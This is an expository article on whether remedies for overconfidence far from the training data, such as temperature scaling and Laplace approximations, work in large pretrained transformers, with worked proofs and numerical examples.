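# Do remedies for overconfidence far from the training data work in large pretrained transformers?

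## The question and the terms it needs

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. Engineers fit the classifier to labelled examples, called its training data, but people can later give it any input. A dog-breed classifier returns a breed and a probability for it even when the input is a photograph of a lorry. Overconfidence far from the training data means giving a high probability in such a case.

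Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero) approach full confidence on almost any input as the input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. Researchers designed several remedies for small image networks of this kind. Many classifiers now start instead as a large transformer, which a laboratory trains on a vast general collection of text or images and a user then adjusts with a modest set of labelled examples.

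Suppose a user fine-tunes a large pretrained transformer on a few thousand multiple-choice questions about school science, then gives it a question about marine insurance, or a string of random characters, with the same four answer letters. How much probability does the model assign to the letter it chooses? If that probability is too high, does a remedy developed for small image networks lower it without making the model's answers on school science worse?

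### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are 84.4, 11.4 and 4.2 per cent. Confidence is the largest probability, here 84.4 per cent.

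The softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, but doubling every logit raises the confidence to 98.0 per cent, and multiplying the original logits by ten raises it to about two billionths below 1. Three equal logits give each class a probability of one third, the lowest confidence a three-class model can have. The probabilities always sum to 1 across the listed classes, so they cannot show that none of the classes fits.

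### Calibration, error and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, to take the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

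$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with an average confidence of 95 per cent and gets 85 right, then makes another 100 with an average confidence of 65 per cent and gets 61 right. The gaps are 10 and 4 percentage points, so the ECE is 7 points. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that ECE is sensitive to bin size. ECE also doesn't measure whether a model is more confident on easy cases than on hard ones. A model that has 70 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time has an ECE of zero.

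Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average of $-\log p$ over the test examples, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right answer. In the three-class example above, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is right and 3.17 if the third is. Doubling the logits lowers the smaller loss to 0.02 and raises the larger to 6.02, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. Expected NLL is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, as Guo and colleagues note. But NLL depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a fall in NLL does not by itself prove that calibration improved.

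ECE and NLL both require a right answer for every test example, and the photograph of a lorry has none among the dog breeds. For out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs like this one, which come from a different source than the training data, researchers therefore often test whether a score, such as low confidence, distinguishes them from familiar inputs. The standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

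A classifier can have a high AUROC and still be grossly overconfident. Suppose a dog-breed classifier has confidences of 99.9, 99.8, 99.5 and 96 per cent on four photographs of dogs, and of 97, 95, 94 and 92 per cent on four photographs of lorries. The lorry has the lower confidence in 15 of the 16 possible dog-lorry pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. An operator who knew to reject everything below 95.5 per cent would catch three of the four lorries and lose no dogs. Yet the average confidence on the lorries is 94.5 per cent and every one of those answers is wrong, so anyone who took the probabilities at face value would be misled on all four.

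Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen to minimise NLL on labelled examples held out from training. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, while the predicted class stays the same.

With $T = 2$, the confidence in the three-class example falls from 84.4 to 62.9 per cent. The method takes almost no computation, and in tests by Guo and colleagues it cut the ECE of one 110-layer image network from 16.5 to 1.3 points, so a remedy that takes more computation is worth using only if it works better. The method's weakness is that $T$ is fitted to held-out examples, which Guo and colleagues assume come from the same source as the test examples, so the fit does not account for inputs from elsewhere. With only two classes, the method also cannot improve a ranking by confidence, because dividing every gap by the same number leaves the gaps in the same order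 (with more classes, some inputs can change places). Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model makes no errors on a small held-out set, the best-fitting $T$ is zero, and the method then increases the overconfidence it was meant to reduce.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, operates on a sequence of vectors. For text, a tokenizer splits the input into tokens (words or fragments of words), and an embedding table maps each token to a learned vector. For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, split the picture into square patches, which serve as tokens, and used a learned linear map to turn each patch's pixels into a vector. In both cases, the model adds information about each token's position.

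A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. Linear maps produce a query, a key and a value from each vector; the layer compares every query with every key, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and averages the values by those weights:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

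Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. A feed-forward layer then applies two linear maps, with a nonlinear function between them, to each position separately. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU as the nonlinear function, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues used GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Attention and the feed-forward layer each have a residual connection, which adds the operation's input to its output, so the result is $x + f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$.

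The remaining part is layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed in *Layer Normalization*. In the form that *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives for transformers, it maps entry $i$ of a vector $x$ to

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b_i$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's own entries, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. With $g_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$, the vector (2, 4, 6) becomes roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and so does (20, 40, 60). Ba and colleagues list this indifference to the scale of a single input as a property that two rival methods, batch and weight normalisation, lack. It is an obvious complication for any theorem about inputs that grow without limit. The placing of the operation varies: Vaswani and colleagues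 normalised after each residual connection, Dosovitskiy and colleagues before each attention or feed-forward block and once more at the end of the stack.

Finally, an output head, usually a single linear map, converts a vector from the top of the stack into logits. A language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, use it as a classifier on multiple-choice questions by selecting the logits of the answer letters.

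### Two training sets and two meanings of "far"

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a general collection of data, for instance by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Fine-tuning is the short stage that follows, on data for one task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained models on collections of between 1.3 million and 303 million images, then fine-tuned them on benchmarks including VTAB, which has 1,000 labelled examples per task. Before fine-tuning, they replaced the pretrained head with a new one whose weights were all zero. This head gives every class the same logit, so the model starts with a confidence of $1/K$ on every input, where $K$ is the number of classes. Any confidence above that level therefore arises during fine-tuning, although the features the head uses come largely from pretraining.

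Fine-tuning all the weights of a very large model is expensive, and users often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) in its place. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 8, then $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. The adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, one for every 256 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the pretrained one. After training, the user can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the model without extra computation, as *BaLoRA* (2026) also describes. The small count matters here because a probability distribution over 65,536 weights is far easier to handle than one over nearly 17 million.

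The two stages also appear to differ in calibration. Mattei and Loureiro describe language models as somewhat well calibrated after pretraining and less so after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that scarce fine-tuning data may contribute to the problem.

"Far from the training data" is ambiguous for a pretrained model because, unlike a small network trained from scratch, it has two training sets. An input can be far from the fine-tuning data but near the pretraining data. A lorry is such an input for a dog-breed classifier whose pretraining images included street scenes, as is a passage on marine insurance for a language model pretrained on a broad sample of text and fine-tuned on school science. Random characters are probably far from both sets. An input can also be near the fine-tuning data but far from the pretraining data. VTAB includes medical and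 satellite images, and a model fine-tuned on a particular kind of scan may handle such scans well even if its pretraining data hardly covered them.

The distinction affects whether high confidence is a fault. A language model may have learned enough in pretraining to answer the insurance question correctly, in which case high confidence is justified, however far the question is from the fine-tuning data. We can tell only by checking the model's accuracy. High confidence about the lorry is never justified, because no breed is correct. The distinction is also hard to apply in practice, because outsiders often cannot inspect the pretraining data. The largest dataset that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used, for example, is internal to Google. A claim that an input is "out of distribution" for a pretrained model usually means that it is unlike the fine-tuning data.

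### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof holds for every network and input that meet its assumptions, but it doesn't settle other cases. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Measurements of pretrained models fill part of that gap by showing how high their confidence is, but only on the inputs tested.

Some remedies replace the output head with a Gaussian-process head, whose uncertainty grows as an input's features move away from the training features. Others use a Bayesian adapter, a low-rank adapter that has a distribution over its weights instead of one fitted value for each. A remedy can improve ECE or NLL over the untreated model just by softening all probabilities. Comparing it with temperature scaling on the same model and data can show whether it does more than that.

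Some researchers go further and use a model's uncertainty to make a decision, such as whether to hand a case to a person. Their tests come closest to showing whether a remedy is useful in practice. But if the decision depends only on which inputs have the lowest confidence, a model can do well and still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, for example by being 94 per cent confident in its label for a lorry.

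## The proofs about ReLU networks and the Gaussian remedy

A ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. In any region of input space where no unit switches between the two, each unit multiplies its input by a fixed 1 or 0, so the whole network computes a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector). For example, if a network has one input $x$ and one hidden unit, and its output is $3\max(0, x-1) + 2$, then the output is 2 when $x$ is below 1 and $3x - 1$ when $x$ is above 1.

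A fully connected network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine in each. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling preserve this structure, so the proof by Hein and colleagues covers the usual small image networks.

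Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a region and come back, since convexity would put the stretch in between inside the region too. With finitely many regions to cross, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^{\top} x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of the region's matrix $V$ and $a_k$ is a constant. Every logit is now a straight line in $\alpha$, and the class $k^*$ with the steepest line pulls away from the others. Its probability is

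$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} \exp\!\bigl(\alpha\,(v_l - v_{k^*})^{\top} x + a_l - a_{k^*}\bigr)}$$

and tends to 1, because every exponent tends to minus infinity.

Suppose the logits of three classes have slopes of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 along the ray, and constants of 0, 1 and 0. At $\alpha = 10$ the logits are 5, 4 and −2, and the confidence is 73 per cent. At $\alpha = 50$, further from the training data, they are 25, 16 and −10, and the confidence rises to 99.99 per cent.

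Temperature scaling can't fix this. With $T = 10$, the confidence in the example still reaches 99.99 per cent, at $\alpha = 455$ instead of 50. Any fixed $T$ only moves the rise to a larger $\alpha$, and a $T$ large enough to move it very far would also flatten the probabilities on familiar inputs.

### What the proof needs

The argument has three premises:

- The input is a vector of continuous numbers that can grow without limit.
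- The map from input to logits is piecewise affine, with finitely many regions.
- No region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows.

Without the last premise, two classes could keep a constant gap along the whole ray and share the probability between them. The result also holds only for "almost any" input, because two different rows can give equal slopes in a few exceptional directions. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical rows in a normally trained network. They can occur, for example if every unit in the last hidden layer is off throughout a region, but no known training method would force this in all the outer regions.

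The first two premises are more restrictive. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove a related theorem for inputs with one growing feature. They leave open whether it extends to GELU units, and note that arguments about limits can't be used for categorical inputs. Both points matter for transformers. Unbounded outputs aren't unique to ReLU networks, though. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that infinitely wide networks without layer normalisation can also have them after training.

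Images violate the first premise, but Hein and colleagues found that overconfidence can still appear within the permitted range of pixel values. For images of uniform random noise, they looked for the smallest scaling factor that brought a network to 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). They then moved the scaled images back into the permitted range, and the networks still gave between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of them a confidence above 95 per cent.

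Multiplying uniformly random pixel values by 28.1 puts about 96 per cent of them above the maximum, so these images are nearly white. On less extreme inputs, the same networks were overconfident but far from certain. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 80 per cent on house numbers and 82.5 per cent on smoothed noise, compared with 94.9 per cent on its own test images.

Hein and colleagues also tried training the network to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10 this reduced confidence on ordinary noise to 10 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes, without reducing accuracy. But average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred other classes, was still 76.4 per cent. The scaling factor needed for 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so confidence grew more slowly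 with distance from the training data but still approached the same limit.

Removing overconfidence arbitrarily far from the training data requires a different kind of model. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence falls towards $1/K$ in radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training point. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) makes confidence fall by combining a ReLU classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

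Averaging several ReLU networks is less reliable. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the uncertainty scores of such ensembles settle at fixed values as a feature grows, provided that no entry of the relevant matrices is zero. If five networks each become certain far from the training data, their average confidence settles at 60 per cent when they split three to two between two classes, and at 100 per cent when they all agree. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the theorem establishes, since a score that settles at high uncertainty could still detect them.

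### A Gaussian over the weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, attribute this overconfidence to point estimates of the weights. Ordinary training returns a single set of weights $\hat\theta$ that minimises a loss, even if many other sets fit the data almost as well. Far from the data, these sets can give very different predictions, so a model that averages over them should be less certain there.

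Such an average needs a distribution over the weights. The usual training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the total negative log-likelihood on the training data plus a penalty on large weights. If we treat the penalty as a prior belief that each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$, then $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$ is proportional to the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) date the method to the eighteenth century and credit David MacKay with bringing it to neural networks.

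One expands the loss around $\hat\theta$ to second order. The first-order term vanishes because $\hat\theta$ is a minimum, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^{\top}\Bigl(H + \tfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\Bigr)(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at $\hat\theta$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior has mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance

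$$\Sigma = \Bigl(H + \tfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The Gaussian is narrower where the loss curves more steeply. For a single weight with a total curvature of 4, the variance is 1/4.

The method requires no retraining, so a user can apply it to a downloaded network. The obstacle is the size of $H$, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. To get around this, a user can approximate $H$ or give a distribution to only some of the weights, most simply those of the last layer. Yang and colleagues later gave a distribution to only the weights of a low-rank adapter.

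### Why confidence levels off

With two classes only the gap between the logits matters, so one can treat the gap as a single logit $f$ and write the probability of the first class as $\sigma(f) = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$. A Gaussian over the weights makes $f$ uncertain too, with some mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average of $\sigma(f)$ over this uncertainty has no exact formula, but a standard approximation is $\sigma(z)$ with

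$$z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,v}}$$

The factor $\pi/8$ comes from replacing $\sigma$ with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, which has a similar shape and can be averaged exactly. The confidence, $\sigma(|z|)$, falls as the variance rises, but the predicted class stays the same because $z$ and $m$ always have the same sign. Under this formula, the remedy therefore does not reduce accuracy.

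In the last-layer version, the earlier layers turn the input into fixed features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer's weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The logit then has mean $\mu^{\top}\phi$ and variance $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi$. In the outermost region of a ray the features are affine, $\phi(\alpha x) = \alpha Ux + c$, so for large $\alpha$ the mean grows like $\alpha$ and the variance like $\alpha^2$. The formula takes the square root of the variance, so its numerator and denominator both grow like $\alpha$, which cancels:

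$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} |z(\alpha x)| = \frac{|\mu^{\top} Ux|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,(Ux)^{\top}\Sigma\,(Ux)}} \;\le\; \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the Gaussian's variance in its narrowest direction. The bound is finite and doesn't depend on the input, so confidence stays below a fixed value less than 1.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over the weights of all layers. They approximate the logit as a linear function of small changes in the weights. The logit's sensitivity to those changes grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the same cancellation occurs.

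A model with one weight shows the size of the effect. Let the logit be $f = wx$, where $w$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The logit then has mean $2x$ and variance $x^2$.

| Input $x$ | Confidence with $w$ fixed at 2 | Confidence with the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.944 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.959 |
| 100 | 1 (rounded) | 0.960 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.961 |

The limit is $\sigma\bigl(2/\sqrt{\pi/8}\bigr)$, or about 0.96. The exact average is slightly higher. Far from the data, the only remaining uncertainty is about the sign of $w$. When $x$ is very large and positive, the first class gets a probability near 1 if $w$ is positive and near 0 if $w$ is negative, so the average equals the probability that $w$ is positive, which is 0.977.

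A confidence of 96 per cent is still high for an input a hundred times larger than any in the training data. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the formula would give a limit of 99.8 per cent, and the theorem would still hold.

### The price on familiar inputs

The ceiling depends on the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, which users often adjust after training. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence never rises as $\sigma_0^2$ increases, and that it returns to the point estimate's confidence as $\sigma_0^2$ approaches zero. This holds for every input, so raising the prior variance to lower confidence far from the training data also lowers it near the training data.

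In the one-weight model, suppose the data contribute a curvature of 0.25. A prior variance of 4/3 then gives $w$ the standard deviation of 1 used above. As the prior variance grows without bound, the standard deviation approaches 2 and the far-away limit falls from 0.96 to 0.83. It can't fall further, because the curvature from the data keeps the standard deviation below 2. The confidence at $x = 1$, where the training data might lie, also falls, from 0.84 to 0.78.

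The same trade-off appears in experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues. For each of four image collections, they trained networks on the two classes that are hardest to tell apart, then measured average confidence on test images and on noise images multiplied by 100. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 50 per cent.

| Training data | Test images: point estimate | Test images: temperature scaling | Test images: last-layer Laplace | Scaled noise: point estimate | Scaled noise: temperature scaling | Scaled noise: last-layer Laplace |
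|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 50.6 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 98.2 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 74.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

The Laplace approximation clearly does what the theorem predicts on scaled noise, unlike temperature scaling. But it also lowers confidence on familiar images by 19 to 28 points. A digit classifier is unlikely to be wrong on a fifth of its test images, so the treated MNIST network is probably underconfident on digits. *Affine Invariant Ensemble Transform Methods to Improve Predictive Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2023) likewise reports that last-layer Laplace gives lower confidence on and near the training data than the sampling methods tested in the paper.

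The comparison also somewhat favours the Laplace approximation. Kristiadi and colleagues chose its prior variance partly by how uncertain the network became on uniform noise, and the far-away test uses uniform noise on a larger scale. But they fitted the temperature only to familiar images.

### More than two classes

The theorems cover only binary classification. Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with ten classes, and far from the data the benefit was uneven. On noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace cut confidence from 98.7 to 17.4 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100 to 99.9 per cent for an MNIST network. A Laplace approximation over all layers with a more detailed covariance cut the MNIST figure to 55.6 per cent, but took 151 seconds to make predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the untreated network.

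The Laplace approximation's large gains came on inputs that no camera would produce. On unfamiliar photographs of normal brightness, its advantage over temperature scaling was small. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on images of house numbers was 62.5 per cent untreated, 54.6 with temperature scaling and 45.9 with last-layer Laplace. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, hardly changed, at 0.958, 0.961 and 0.964 in the same order.

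Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, removed the remaining overconfidence by adding a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU features. The variance then grows like $\alpha^3$ instead of $\alpha^2$, and they proved that confidence falls to $1/K$ in the limit for any number of classes $K$. If the variance in the one-weight model were $x^3$, the confidence at $x = 100$ would be 0.58 instead of 0.96.

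### Dependence on the features

Gillis and Trappenberg name two limitations of the last-layer approximation: the Gaussian has a single peak, and the method ignores uncertainty about the features. The second limitation need not matter in a small network. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) tested a network with one hidden layer of 200 units and found that the variance grew with distance from the training data whether the distribution covered only the last layer or the whole network.

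It matters more when the features do not separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The variance $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi$ depends on the input only through its features. If the earlier layers give a lorry the same features as a dog, the last-layer approximation predicts the same breed for both, with the same confidence.

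## Whether the proofs apply to transformers

The proof by Hein and colleagues needs an input that can grow without limit and a network that is affine in each of finitely many regions. Text inputs can't grow in this way, and attention isn't affine in such regions, so the proof doesn't apply to transformers. They could still be overconfident for other reasons. Layer normalisation matters most here, because it rules out complete certainty far from the training data but still allows near-certainty. It also limits how much a Gaussian over the weights can lower the model's confidence.

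### Can the input grow?

A text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot be scaled the way a vector can. A researcher could multiply the embedding vector for "cat" by ten, but no user could type text that produces the result. A theorem about rays in embedding space would therefore not apply to text.

An image's pixel values can be scaled up only until the brightest pixel reaches the maximum, so a photograph whose brightest pixel is at 80 per cent of the maximum can be scaled by a factor of at most 1.25.

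The one direction that stays open is length, since a user can always add more tokens. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove what happens to attention in that case. With a finite vocabulary, the embeddings lie in a bounded set. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map a closed and bounded set to another one. Attention takes averages, which can't leave the range of the vectors it averages. The attention scores therefore lie between two constants $m$ and $M$ however many tokens $n$ there are, and the weight on any single token is at most

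$$\frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{M-m}}{n}$$

which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Attention that picks out one token in a short text must eventually spread across a long one.

The bound on attention weights may take effect only on very long inputs. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores, $M - m$, in the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread was 5.69, and a head with that spread could put no more than 7.4 per cent of its weight on any one token at that length. The widest spread was 14.78, and for such a head the bound does not limit the weight on a token until the input exceeds about 2.6 million tokens.

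By the same reasoning, if the position vectors are also bounded, the output head's logits stay within fixed limits at any input length, so extra tokens cannot drive confidence to 1 as increasing the scaling factor $\alpha$ does in a ReLU network. Longer inputs can still cause errors. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network to find the largest of up to 16 items, and its attention spread more evenly across the items as they gave it more of them. They also prove that this spreading must lead to misclassified inputs.

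Their theorem doesn't show whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Some evidence suggests that language models become less certain as they write. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found that the entropy of the next-token probabilities rises as a generated text grows longer. Higher entropy means that the probability is spread over more tokens, the opposite of what happens along a ray. But that finding is about text the models wrote, not unfamiliar text from a user.

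### Is the map piecewise affine?

Attention multiplies a projection of one token by a projection of another, so its scores are quadratic in the input. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) expands the scores for an input $X$ after a change $P$ is added. The new scores are the scores of $X$ plus the scores of $P$ plus two cross terms, which a linear operation would not produce. The softmax applied to the scores is also nonlinear, as are GELU and layer normalisation.

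Kim and colleagues also measured the effect by moving ImageNet photographs along a straight line in 50 small steps and tracking the features just before the output head. In two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, the features moved along nearly straight paths. In two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the paths turned sharply in the first steps. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with GELU and layer normalisation, behaved like the transformers, so attention isn't the only cause.

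The whole path was short, changing each pixel by at most 5 per cent of its range, and the transformers' feature paths became nearly straight if the researchers first randomly perturbed the image. The experiment shows that the second premise fails near real photographs, but not whether it holds far from them.

A curved activation function would not by itself prevent overconfidence far from the data. GELU turns 3 into 2.996 and −3 into −0.004, so on large inputs it is nearly a ReLU. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* includes a proof that the two functions match exactly in the limit of large inputs, after their outputs are divided by the scale of the input. Gated units, common in recent language models, multiply two projections of the same vector, so their output can grow with the square of $\alpha$ and the model can become nearly certain at a smaller $\alpha$.

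Without normalisation, attention scores would also grow like $\alpha^2$. Nearly all the weight would then fall on one token, whose value vector would grow with $\alpha$. *SSA* (2025) reports a similar collapse in models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. When large-magnitude inputs are present, their softmax attention concentrates on a single token, relevant or not. A transformer without normalisation would therefore probably have the same fault as a ReLU network, although the original proof doesn't cover it.

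### Why layer normalisation prevents certainty

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) proves that confidence can approach 1 only if the gap between the top logit and every other logit grows without limit. The paper notes that layer normalisation prevents this, because it returns a vector of limited size, so everything computed from that vector, including the logits, is bounded. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because it rescales test inputs by statistics from the training data, and an extreme input stays extreme.

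The argument requires that no residual connection carry an unnormalised vector past the last normalisation to the head. The usual designs satisfy this, including the vision transformers of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. For a language model, *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) gives the logits as

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h)$$

where $h$ is the vector at the top of the stack and $W_U$ is the output matrix.

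A bound on the logits does not establish whether they converge along a ray or what their limit would be. No published proof seems to cover a vision transformer on a scaled image, so the following derivation is original. It assumes a "pre-norm" model, in which each block normalises its input, computes an update from the result and adds the update to the unnormalised input.

Let $x_j$ be the pixels of patch $j$, $E$ the learned map from pixels to vectors, and $c_j$ a constant that includes the position vector. Multiplying the image by $\alpha$ gives the first layer the vector

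$$h_j^{(0)} = \alpha E x_j + c_j$$

The model also has a class token, an extra learned vector that collects information from the patches and goes to the output head. Its starting value doesn't depend on the image.

1. **Patches after normalisation.** As $\alpha$ grows, $c_j$ becomes negligible and the normalised patch vector approaches the one that $E x_j$ alone would give. Suppose $E x_j = (2, 4, 6)$ and $c_j = (3, 0, 0)$. With $g_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$, the normalised vector is (0, −1.22, 1.22) at $\alpha = 1$, (−1.19, −0.07, 1.26) at $\alpha = 10$ and (−1.22, −0.01, 1.23) at $\alpha = 100$. The limit is (−1.22, 0, 1.22).
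2. **Updates.** Attention and the feed-forward layers receive only normalised vectors, so each update they add is bounded. After any number of layers, a patch vector is still $\alpha E x_j$ plus something bounded, and its normalised form has the same limit at every layer, apart from that layer's own $g$ and $b$.
3. **Class token.** This vector starts at a fixed value and receives a finite number of updates. Each is a continuous function of normalised vectors that converge, so the class token converges as well. The final normalisation and the head are continuous, so the logits reach finite limits.

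The confidence therefore tends to a value below 1. (A completely black patch stays at $c_j$ and doesn't affect the argument.)

The derivation doesn't imply that this value is low. On ordinary photographs, each layer revises the patch vectors, and later layers are trained on the revised versions. On a very bright image, the updates are negligible compared with $\alpha E x_j$, so every layer receives essentially the unrevised patch vector. Later layers never received such vectors in training, so these vectors could affect the class token in almost any way.

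No published experiment seems to have measured a pretrained transformer's confidence on images multiplied by large factors. The closest results, the small steps by Kim and colleagues and the attention collapse in *SSA*, do not measure confidence far from the training data.

### How confident a bounded model can be

Take a head that reads a normalised vector $\phi$ with $d$ entries. If we move the learned gains and offsets into the head, the length of $\phi$ is at most $\sqrt{d}$. The gap between the logits of classes $i$ and $k$ then satisfies

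$$|z_i - z_k| \;\le\; \|w_i - w_k\|\,\sqrt{d} \;+\; |b_i - b_k|$$

where $w_i$ and $w_k$ are the classes' weight vectors and $b_i$ and $b_k$ now stand for their constant terms. The base-size vision transformer has $d = 768$, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 27.7. If the weight vectors differ by a vector of length 0.5 and the constants are equal, the gap can be as large as 13.9. With two classes, the confidence is then 99.9999 per cent. A length of 0.5 isn't much either: it corresponds to a typical difference of 0.018 in each of the 768 weights.

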